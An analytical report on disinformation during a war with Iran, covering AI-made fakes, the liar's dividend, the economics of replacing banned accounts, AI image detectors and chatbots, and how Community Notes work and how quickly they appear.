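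Like recycled footage, the celebrity pictures and the radar picture can often be exposed by finding the original, which is usually still online. But they help the forger because most of their details are real.

### Real pictures called fake

When fakes are common, people can dismiss genuine evidence by calling it fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Marchl and colleagues found that false claims about the war increasingly involved calling genuine evidence fake.

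After Iran named its new supreme leader, The New York Times published a photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran. An X account claimed that AI had generated it, but a photojournalist had taken it. Although the account could make this claim without evidence, anyone defending the photograph had to establish who took it.

The most serious case involved a girls' primary school in Minab, where Iranian authorities said strikes on the first day of the war had killed 168 people, many of them children. Preliminary investigations found that the United States was probably responsible. On 3 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of graves being dug for the victims. The next day an X user, Shashank Shekhar Jha, responded to another picture of the burial site by claiming it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News found that this supposed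 fact-check was false.

Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group Witness told the Reuters Institute that Iranian opposition media and diaspora accounts had also dismissed verified images of the dead for reasons such as "the lighting is too good", without using any forensic method. After RTVE published a genuine image of the destroyed school, X's chatbot Grok told users for hours that the picture was old and called the news reports a hoax.

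People who doubted the Minab pictures had some reason for suspicion. An AI-generated picture of the burials was circulating alongside the real ones, and according to Full Fact, the account that seems to have been the first to post it admitted that it was made with AI. The Iranian embassy's fabricated picture of a bloody backpack also referred to Minab. Alimardani called the irony "devastating", because the regime had illustrated real deaths with a fake picture, and the exposure of that picture then helped people who denied the bombing.

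Rumours spread that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead, and Grok wrongly identified genuine videos of him as deepfakes. On 15 March he released a video in which he joked about the rumours, and people called that AI-generated as well. GetReal Security, a company that analyses suspect media, found no sign that it was, and other footage of the same event showed that the video was authentic. Two weeks earlier, his own account had used an artificial Farsi voice, which probably added to the suspicion.

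Some pictures are part real and part AI-generated. A photograph of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet spread widely, and several media outlets published it. The pilot had four fingers on each hand, and the file contained Google's SynthID watermark. But as far as AFP could tell, the encounter took place. A video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite images confirmed the location, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Somebody had apparently used AI to sharpen a real picture. A watermark detector would correctly report that Google's AI had processed the file, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the encounter never happened.

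American politicians used the fakes to attack the press. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, correctly said that the carrier had not burned. But Donald Trump accused Western media of "close coordination" with Iran without giving evidence, and Brendan Carr, who chairs the agency that licenses American broadcasters, threatened to revoke their licences over coverage of the war.

Investigators who document possible war crimes can still identify genuine images, but it takes them longer. Sam Dubberley, who runs the digital investigations team at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that obvious fakes were quick to rule out but the public's doubts slowed his team down. Organisations like his keep photographs and videos for possible trials. They used to have to show where and when a picture was taken, and now they must also show that AI did not make or alter it.

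## What it costs to replace a banned account

Large platforms usually require new users to enter a code sent by text message, which ties each account to a phone and, the platforms hope, to a person. But sellers with thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers now receive these codes and pass them on to customers, typically for less than 30 cents each, according to The Jerusalem Post. That fee is roughly the minimum cost of replacing a banned account.

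### What the Cambridge researchers measured

*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study by University of Cambridge researchers published in *Science* in December 2025, presents an index of the daily price of text-message verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. That price covers only the verification code, and an operator still needs a name, a picture and something to post.

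According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team gathered prices by identifying 17 sellers and focusing on the ten with the most web traffic. Four of these supply the index at any one time, with others in reserve. A script records each seller's price and stock for every combination of country and platform, and the team averages the prices, weighted by stock. If one seller has 900 codes at 10 cents and another has 100 at 50 cents, the average is 14 cents.

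These are asking prices on the open market. The researchers suspected some sellers of reselling other people's numbers, so the index may count some stock twice. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, said governments often use their own closed systems, though he suspects they outsource some work to smaller sellers.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that when researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms now block them. If the less reliable seller charged 10 cents a code and kept the money for failures, each working account would cost about 48 cents.

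### Why prices differ

In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese phone number, $3.24 with an Australian one, $0.26 with an American one, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. SIM cards are expensive in Japan and Australia, and buyers there have to show photo ID. Sellers can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. They recover its cost from popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, and any further sales are profit.

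The Japanese price does little to protect Japanese readers, because an operator can register an X account with a British phone number and post in Japanese. The price matters more on messaging apps, where other users can see an account's number.

Some operators skip the code and buy a ready-made account. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) compared prices for such accounts in late 2025. They also bought fake likes, comments and followers, identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered them, and checked five weeks later how many still existed.

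| Platform | Verification code, world average | Ready-made account | Fake accounts gone after five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 | 22% |
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 | 82% |
| YouTube | Not given | €0.067 | 55% |
| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 | 4% |
| Facebook | $0.08 | €0.086 | 39% |
| Bluesky | Not given | €0.116 | 55% |
| VKontakte (Russia) | Not given | €0.715 | 96% |

A finished X account costs less than the world average price of the code needed to open one. This is probably because the average includes expensive countries such as Japan, while people who make accounts in bulk use the cheapest phone numbers they can find.

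Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret high prices as a sign that a platform makes fake accounts harder to create. X removed 82 percent of the fakes, yet its accounts were still almost the cheapest, so the price seems to depend much more on how hard it is to register an account than on what happens to it after the sale.

### Prices before elections

The Cambridge team compared verification prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before each of 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. The team found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram.

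The researchers explain that someone posing as a local voter on a messaging app needs a local phone number, so demand for those numbers rises in the country that is voting. On Facebook, co-leader Jon Roozenbeek pointed out, an account registered in Russia can post about American elections, and most users will never know where it was registered.

This is plausible, but the data don't identify the buyers, and scammers or ordinary political marketers may also be busier before a vote. The increases are only about 11 cents for Telegram verifications, which averaged $0.89, and 15 cents for WhatsApp ones, which averaged $1.02. They may be useful as an early warning, but they wouldn't deter anyone.

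### The account cost of a thousand views

What a ban costs an operator depends on how many people have already seen the account's posts. Let c be the price of an account, v the number of views it gets per hour and h the number of hours before the platform bans it. The account cost per thousand views is then:

1000 × c ÷ (v × h)

We can use $0.10, the average for X, as c. Reach varies widely, but the single-use Doppelganger accounts of June 2024 averaged roughly 3,400 views each, so 1,200 views (50 an hour for 24 hours) is a cautious assumption.

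| Scenario | c | h | Cost per thousand views | Cost of a million views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.10 | 24 | $0.08 | $83 |
| Bans come twice as fast | $0.10 | 12 | $0.17 | $167 |
| Accounts cost ten times more | $1.00 | 24 | $0.83 | $833 |
| Both | $1.00 | 12 | $1.67 | $1,667 |

For comparison, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €130 for 206,234 views of advertisements run from fake accounts, or about €0.63 per thousand. At present prices, disposable accounts are several times cheaper per view than advertising. If accounts cost a dollar each, the two methods would cost about the same.

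A government could easily afford any of these sums. They matter more to people who live off X's payments, which Timothy Graham estimates at about one cent per thousand views. Disposable accounts cost eight cents per thousand views, so these people would lose money on them and need accounts that last.

The formula leaves out several things that would change the answer, including amplifier accounts. The Doppelganger post that imitated Walla News got about 8,000 views with the help of some 300 amplifiers. If X had banned every amplifier after that post, the accounts would have cost about $30, or $3.76 per thousand views. If each amplifier lasted for 50 posts, the cost would fall to about 9 cents per thousand views. Banning amplifiers quickly therefore raises the operator's costs far more than banning the account that published the post.

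The price of the code also leaves out labour. If a worker paid $5 an hour needs three minutes to set up an account, that adds 25 cents, which is more than the code costs. Software can remove most of this labour cost. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues automated registration on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, although Facebook and Bluesky suspended their automated accounts immediately.

The formula also uses average views, even though a few posts get most of the views. Suppose that 999 accounts get 200 views each and one gets a million. The average is still 1,200, but a platform that banned the 999 instantly and missed the last one would prevent only a sixth of the views. The formula treats every account as new, too. An account with followers can reach people as soon as it posts, and a ten-cent replacement doesn't come with followers gained over ten years.

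### How fast a ban has to be

Posts tend to get most of their engagement early, so late removals prevent little of it. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers around the Capitol riot of January 2021. In normal times, posts got 90 percent of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. The median removed post had been up for 21 hours, and removals prevented only 21 percent of the engagement the posts were predicted to get if left up. Days after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts, which prevented less than 1 percent of their predicted engagement.

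We can include this in the model by assuming that interest in a post fades at a constant rate. If 90 percent of views arrive within 30 hours, about 84 percent arrive within 24 hours and 60 percent within 12. Banning an account after 12 hours instead of 24 then raises the cost per view by about 40 percent, rather than doubling it. Halving the views would require a ban after about seven hours. On the same curve, removal at 21 hours prevents 20 percent of views, very close to what Goldstein and colleagues found. The steady rate in the table fits an amplifier that posts all day better than an account that posts once.

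Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated the same problem on a network of about 10,000 users. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it prevented at least 95 percent of the spread. When it took one day on average, it prevented about 60 percent of views, and removal after 46 days made practically no difference. The one-day result looks better than Facebook's partly because, with an average of one day, half the posts disappear within 17 hours.

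They then estimated the real delays from platforms' 2024 filings to the European Union: an average of 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. They excluded X because its filings looked suspicious. The figures cover content that the platforms classed as illegal, which on YouTube was largely copyright violations, so the delays for forged news clips may be shorter or longer.

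Platforms say they usually act within a day of receiving a complaint. Most of the delay must therefore come before anyone complains, and a legal deadline that starts with the complaint can't shorten that part of the delay.

Platforms also respond very differently to complaints. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the surviving fake accounts to the platforms, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, reported 735 TikTok accounts that posed as political parties or candidates in five elections, and TikTok removed 78.9 percent of them. An account with a party's name and logo is easier to judge than one that only likes posts, and TikTok may also pay more attention to an organisation than to an ordinary user.

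### Recognising people who come back

Moderators can act sooner if they recognise a banned user's new account before it does any harm. Many look for a shared internet address, but people in the same building can also have the same one. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, looked for clues in behaviour instead.

The researchers used Wikipedia, where moderators record groups of accounts they have traced to a single user. From these groups they extracted 8,551 cases in which someone opened a new account after a ban and had that one banned too. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited, their writing style and the times they were active.

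The researchers trained a model to spot returning banned users soon after they opened a new account. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Matching a new account to a banned one was easier once the new account had misbehaved enough to attract moderators' attention. At that point, a second model nearly always ranked the right banned account first among the candidates.

People who went on to evade a ban had been active for a median of 18 days before it, compared with 4 hours for other banned users. They had also made more edits (15, compared with 3) and sworn less. It makes sense that people who had put more into their accounts were keener to return.

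The study doesn't measure how often banned users come back, because it includes only those whom moderators caught. Reddit's figures, which Niverthi and colleagues cite, suggest that most returning users go undetected, since moderators there identify only about 10 percent of them.

Writing style is probably a weaker clue for identifying an influence operation, because its staff share accounts and can have an AI model vary the text. But accounts bought in bulk can also be linked by when they were created. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of 8.9 seconds between one account's creation and the next among 734,173 accounts that posted repetitive Chinese-language text on X.

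*Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* found similar bursts of account creation in Twitter data on the 2020 US election. These accounts were more likely to be bots and to share links to unreliable sites. The paper advises against suspending accounts based on their creation date alone, and suggests that platforms show their posts to fewer people instead. This seems the best available response to accounts that post only once, because it reduces views from the first hour.

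### Where bans work

The strongest evidence for bans comes from Twitter. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. A 2024 study in *Nature* examined more than 500,000 users active around the election. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the share of posts linking to misinformation sites fell sharply right after the bans.

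The bans also affected people who kept their accounts. Followers could no longer share the banned users' posts, and other regular spreaders of false claims, including QAnon followers, left by choice. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies moderation and did not work on the paper, called it methodologically strong.

The study could not determine how much of the fall in misinformation on Twitter was due to the bans, because the riot and the news coverage of it coincided with them. Ribeiro added that banned users consistently move to other platforms, where an increase in misinformation may have offset some of the decrease.

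But people who move usually lose much of their audience. Earlier research that Niverthi and colleagues cite found that people banned from Twitter for toxic behaviour became more active on Gab, a smaller network, but lost their audience. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of cybercrime channels on Telegram, found that a median of 43.8 percent of followers moved to replacement channels within a week of a removal. If the same share moved each time and nobody new joined, three removals would leave about 8 percent of the original audience. Those followers wanted stolen goods and pirated films, so they had much more reason to look for a replacement than someone who saw a forged news clip by chance.

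X eventually suspended 710,595 of the accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues studied, ten times as many as Twitter removed in January 2021. The median account had posted for 1.8 days. On a single day in May 2025, the number of posts from these accounts rose from 85,000 to 953,000, so their owners seem to have had no trouble getting more accounts.

Fewer than four in every 10,000 of these posts made political claims, and most reactions to the accounts' biggest posts came from other accounts of the same kind, so a political campaign might behave differently. The difference in followers still explains a lot, because the Twitter users banned in 2021 included prominent activists who had spent years building their audiences, while the spammers had lost almost nothing.

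Platforms seem to suspend mainly accounts that are cheap to replace. In the Twitter data behind *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), suspended users typically had new accounts with little reputation. In one group, the median suspended account was 112 days old and had 21 followers. Banning these accounts is still worthwhile, because thousands of them together can make a post look popular. But a lasting ban on Johnny Midnight, the large X account that spread Storm-1516's stories, would have deprived the operators of an account they couldn't simply buy again.

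### Raising the price, and who else would pay

The Cambridge researchers want governments to regulate SIM cards so that fake accounts cost more. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that sellers use. The index should show whether the law raises British prices.

Russia's experience suggests that one country's law has limited effect. After Russia banned registration on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers, but some in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The trade overall was still growing in August 2026, according to DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), which attributes this partly to weak fraud checks by email providers.

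The Cambridge team also suggests showing each account's country of origin, as X has done on profile pages since November 2025. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be American. According to X, half were outside the United States.

Once the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1 percent less than expected from the behavior of genuinely American ones. The drop was 29.2 percent for accounts in Africa and 24.4 percent for those in Asia, with no clear change for those in Europe. Readers responded to each post as much as before, perhaps because few open an account's profile. Some of the owners may have moved abroad. The mismatched accounts posted more about cryptocurrency and scams than the others but were no more partisan,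 so the labels probably discouraged fraudsters more than propagandists. Many sellers also offer ways to disguise an account's origin.

Identity checks would raise prices much further. If every X account needed a phone number as expensive as a Japanese one, the modelled cost would rise from 8 cents to about $4.11 per thousand views. But platforms would have to stop accepting cheap numbers, including those that millions of genuine users have in Britain and the United States.

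Stricter checks also catch innocent people. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 new accounts belong to banned users. A model about as good as the one for new Wikipedia accounts might catch 75 of them while also flagging a quarter of the other accounts, or 2,475. A moderator could use it to decide which accounts to examine, but automatically banning every flagged account would remove 33 innocent newcomers for each returning user.

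Truong and colleagues warn that platforms facing fines for slow removal may delete lawful posts to be safe. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with strict deadlines partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge. Truong and colleagues recommend removing posts immediately only in obvious cases, and showing doubtful posts to fewer people while moderators review them.

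Document checks take away the anonymity that protects some users from serious harm. Wikipedia doesn't require personal details because exposure could threaten some contributors' "well-being, careers, or even personal safety", according to a passage quoted by Niverthi and colleagues. Document checks would also shut out the hundreds of millions of people who have no official identity document, including refugees without papers. These people are probably concentrated in countries where independent reporting is already scarce.

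*AI-driven disinformation* proposes a narrower rule, under which platforms would check the identity only of political advertisers and accounts with a large reach. This would spare most users and cover the accounts that are hardest to replace. But it would not affect Doppelganger's single-use accounts. It would also heavily burden some of the people who most need a pseudonym, such as an Iranian with a large following who posts footage the government wants to suppress.

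## Detectors, human judgement and Community Notes

A platform can stop a false picture early only if someone recognises it early. Readers may notice that it looks wrong, software may flag it as AI-made, or X's users may attach a Community Note. Journalists also check whether the event it shows happened.

### How well people tell AI images from photographs

Microsoft researchers built an online game, Real or Not, in which players saw 15 pictures and guessed whether each was real or AI-made. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) covers a week of play from August 2024, when about 12,500 people made 287,000 guesses and got 62 percent right. Two-thirds of the pictures they saw involved AI, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67 percent.

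Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes and city scenes. This matters for false news reports because the fake images of the Pentagon explosion, the Qatar radar and the burning Burj Khalifa all showed places. Players also got fewer than half right when someone had used AI to replace one object in a real photograph. The three pictures that fooled the most people were all genuine. Only 12.6 percent of guesses were right for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, in which a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades.

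A larger experiment, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people. Participants correctly identified 76 percent of the AI images and 74 percent of the photographs, but accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 percent. Viewing time also significantly affected accuracy, which supports Alexios Mantzarlis's point that most people scroll past fakes they could have spotted.

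Newer studies have found both higher and lower accuracy, depending on the pictures. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that 1,664 adults got 85 percent right on portraits, half of them made with generators available in July 2025. People on phones scored almost four percentage points lower than people on computers, and accuracy fell with age. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult pictures, and 165 people got only 54 percent right, little better than guessing.

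All these tests probably overstate how well the public spots fake images. Participants knew that many of the pictures were fake and only had to judge them, whereas someone reading about a missile strike is thinking about the strike. People also overestimate their ability to spot AI faces, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), which describes a test of 125 people, 36 of them with exceptional ability to recognise faces.

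Training can help. In an experiment described in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), American intelligence analysts were better at judging pictures after a 30-minute lesson built around 50 AI images and seven real ones. But the lesson took place in 2024 and taught patterns that an expert had found in pictures available then.

Lists of visual flaws go out of date because companies keep improving their generators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows images that four leading tools, released between March 2022 and November 2025, made from the same prompt for a person presenting a diagram in a university meeting room. Each image is more realistic than the last. Tuquero notes that extra fingers no longer give fakes away. She also suggests being suspicious of video clips about eight seconds long, the limit for some generators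 in March 2026, but companies can raise that limit at any time.

A list of warning signs also can't show that a picture is genuine. Illegible lettering on a shop sign is some evidence of a fake, but a picture with neat lettering may be fake too. People who have learned to look for odd light or frozen movement will also find them in real photographs.

### How a detector reaches its answer

A detector is software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made it. For Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, a test of 24 detectors and chatbots, the researchers built a detector called PE-518. They did so in steps that are typical of the field:

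1. They gathered images already labelled as photographs or AI-made.
2. They took an existing vision model, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and attached a small network that turns the list into a score between 0 and 1.
3. They ran the labelled images through the system. When a score was wrong, the training program adjusted the system's internal values slightly to reduce the error.
4. They repeated this and kept the version that did best on a separate set of labelled images.
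5. They set a threshold of 0.5, above which the detector calls an image fake.

A detector works out which features to use from its training images, so it can pick up any difference between the real and AI-generated ones, including accidental differences. In *TextRich* (2026), a collection of images containing a lot of text, all the AI images are PNG files while some of the real ones are JPEGs. A detector trained on such a collection could learn to recognise file formats.

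The score is also easy to misread. One tool gave the voice in the fake Euronews clip about Péter Magyar a score of 99 percent, which means that the file strongly resembles the synthetic examples used in training. It doesn't by itself mean that 99 of every 100 such files are synthetic, because the tool may also give a high score to a genuine recording that resembles those examples.

### From the laboratory to social media

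Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, mostly as supposed evidence for claims about events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. They compared detectors' results on these with results on older test sets. Two of the older sets show where detectors' performance drops. Synthbuster consists largely of images straight from generators. RRDataset, introduced in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), includes images that researchers sent two to six times through services such as X, Facebook and WhatsApp, or photographed from a screen.

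The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of photographs accepted. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Detector | Synthbuster | RRDataset | Circulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 99.8% | 90.7% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | 97.0% | 71.9% | 66.6% |
| DDA | 92.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| OmniAID | 91.6% | 84.9% | 62.5% |

PE-518 caught only 23 percent of the fakes among the circulated images, though it wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of the photographs. The ten detectors of this type caught 28 percent on average. Repeated sharing explains some of the loss but not most of it, at least for PE-518, which still scored over 90 percent on RRDataset.

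Detectors are particularly weak at catching small edits, because nearly all of the original photograph remains. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had gone. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. Yu and colleagues had 20 such pairs of original and edited photographs, and for 17 of them most detectors accepted both pictures.

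Platforms compress pictures to save space, which can also make detection less accurate. Every detector in *RealHD* (2026) lost accuracy as JPEG compression increased. The strongest detector in *TextRich* did worse on compressed and smaller images, probably because it relied on fine detail that compression destroys. Blurring hardly affected it.

New generators cause the steadiest decline in detector accuracy. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested three detectors and three chatbot models on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-made and half real pictures with misleading captions. The detector RINE caught 75 percent of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025. B-Free's detection rate fell from 71 to 42 percent.

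B-Free wrongly flagged 3 percent of the real photographs in Yu and colleagues' study, but 28 percent of the real images from X in Chrysidis and colleagues' study. Some of the second figure may come from wrong labels, since Chrysidis and colleagues sorted the images with keywords and an AI model, and their manual checks found errors in under a tenth. The rest is probably due to differences between the images, because Yu and colleagues took theirs from credited sources, while those from X had been through screenshots, reposting and compression. The higher figure is therefore likely to be closer to the rate on a platform.

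### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated, and on portraits the best chatbots have become more accurate than people. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 models with the 1,664 adults in the earlier study, using the same pictures. In June 2026 the best models scored about 87 percent, roughly level with people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for people in their twenties and 66 percent for those in their sixties.

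The models make lopsided mistakes, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but called 23 percent of the real ones AI. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87 percent of all the pictures, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called almost everything real. Human participants showed no such bias at any age. The models were also inconsistent. When Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different labelled examples before the questions, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once.

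AI-generated news pictures are harder to detect than AI-generated portraits. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 40.5 percent of the fakes that Yu and colleagues collected. The best model in that test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the real photographs. The models received only the image and could use little or no extended reasoning, so a chatbot that can search the web may do better.

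Chatbots outperform detectors partly because they also use what surrounds the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a post about a train because it showed the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When the researchers cropped the post to the picture alone, the model classified it as plausible news footage. The chatbots' detection rate fell by 45 percentage points across 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, but barely changed where cropping removed neither.

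Chatbots also use information about events to judge pictures. The Chinese model Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right. This information is scarcest just after an event, when false pictures spread fastest. Grok, for example, gave wrong answers about the real picture of the bombed school in Minab. The analyst Tal Hagin advises people to open the sources a chatbot gives and never to rely on its summary alone.

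### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a platform runs a detector on a million images, of which 1 percent are fake. The detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags only 2 percent of real pictures, which is much better than any detector did in the tests of circulated images. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 real pictures, so about two out of three flags are wrong.

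If p is the share of images that are fake, r the share of fakes caught and w the share of real pictures wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct is:

(p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

Because real pictures vastly outnumber fakes, w matters more than r. The table applies the same assumption of 1 percent to measured results.

| Checker and test | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
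|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined detector | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, circulated fakes | 6,000 | 15,500 | 28% |
| PE-518, circulated fakes | 2,300 | 17,000 | 12% |
| B-Free, images from X | 5,300 | 275,000 | 2% |

A moderator who spent one minute on each of the imagined detector's 29,300 flags would need about 488 hours. Removing the flagged pictures automatically would be much quicker, but it would delete genuine ones, possibly including a witness's only photograph of an attack.

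Detectors are far more useful on images that have already been filtered in some other way. If half the images in a queue are fake, perhaps because users have already reported them, 98 percent of the imagined detector's flags would be correct. It therefore makes sense to use a detector to decide which reported images a person should look at first.

Even a perfect detector would flag an honest AI illustration and pass a real photograph with a false caption. Chrysidis and colleagues classified 66,000 Community Notes about misleading images. Sixty percent concerned real pictures in a false context, 23 percent edited pictures and 16 percent AI-made ones. Among notes on videos, 76 percent concerned real footage and 13 percent AI-made footage.

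### The rule behind a Community Note

Volunteers write Community Notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so X's software estimates why people gave the ratings they did. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

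The software uses only the ratings and chooses the values on the right that fit them best. It infers each rater's viewpoint from the notes that person has liked and disliked, without anyone stating a political position.

When only one of two opposing camps rates a note helpful, the viewpoint term in the Community Notes model can explain the pattern, so the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. A note saying that a video of an explosion in Iran really shows Tianjin in 2015 gets a higher estimate if people from both camps rate it helpful, because the viewpoint term can't account for their agreement. X shows a note once its helpfulness reaches 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, provided it passes some further tests.

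The model also holds back notes with few ratings, in effect by adding about nine imaginary raters who contribute nothing. With 10 real ratings, a note's ratings must exceed what the model would otherwise predict by an average of 0.76 points, compared with 0.47 for a note with 50. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note approved, but it also blocks many good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met the model's other main conditions and found that a third would have passed if they had kept getting ratings as good as those they already had. Most of the notes old enough to judge got no more ratings after their third day.

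The rule is less effective against people trying to block a note. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they targeted.

### One note for every copy of a picture

Twitter launched notes on images on 30 May 2023, eight days after the false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. A contributor could attach a note to a picture, and Twitter would show it on "recent & future matching images", according to Social Media Today. At first only contributors with a record of writing successful notes could write them. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* reports that Twitter set the matching to avoid wrong matches, so it would miss some copies.

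Community Notes can show a note written for one image or video on other posts that carry it, which is potentially the most useful tool against a picture with many posters. A single note could in principle reach all of the 300 or more posts that carried the AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. In practice the matching has been inconsistent. In a 2023 review of posts about the Israel-Hamas war, ProPublica found debunked pictures with a note on one post and none on another. About 80 percent of the 2,000 debunked posts it checked had no note.

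Meta adopted X's approach in 2025 but is more cautious about copying notes. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, it copies a note to identical or nearly identical posts only if enough contributors agree that the note belongs there. This protects posts that use a false picture to debunk it, but it requires another vote.

### Most notes come late or never

X publishes about 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta publishes 6 percent, according to figures that Laprevotte cites. Other studies give different delays because they time different steps. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that it took a median of 10.4 hours for someone to write a first note on a misleading health post on X, and another 7.2 hours for the note to get a verdict. Almost 88 percent of those notes never got a verdict.

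Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for real images with misleading captions. The delay matters because AI images are more likely to go viral. Their share of the most popular 1 percent of posts was about one and a half times their share of all the image posts studied.

Once somebody writes a note, raters agree slightly more often about AI images than about miscaptioned ones. The difference is larger for video, where about 36 percent of posts with AI videos got at least one note with a verdict, compared with 30 percent of posts with miscaptioned footage. This is plausible, because whether AI made a video is a narrower question than what the video proves.

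Raters agree least about politics. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74 percent of accurate notes about the 2024 US election. Influence operations choose divisive subjects, so their posts are probably among the hardest to attach a note to.

Studies that Laprevotte cites found that adding a Community Note to a post reduced its reposts by 45 to 62 percent, and others found that authors were more likely to delete a post with a note. But X has typically shown notes only after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If a note halves the remaining 20 percent, it prevents a tenth of the total engagement. This may be why an analysis of the system's wider launch, which Chrysidis and colleagues cite, found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts.

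### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, though people still rate every note. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by X's own team, reports that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 percent a year later. The company's own program, built on Grok models, wrote 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026 while using only 22 percent of volunteers' ratings. It needs fewer ratings because it deletes its notes when early reactions are poor.

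The programs get lists of posts that X users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking something like "@grok is this true?" Half the posts on the longest list are already more than three hours old when they appear there, and a fake that nobody questions never appears. Still, a note written at three hours would be a great improvement over a first note at 11.7 hours. If raters took six hours in both cases, and interest in the post faded at the rate Goldstein and colleagues measured on Facebook, about half its engagement would still be to come when the earlier note appeared, compared with about a quarter for the later one.

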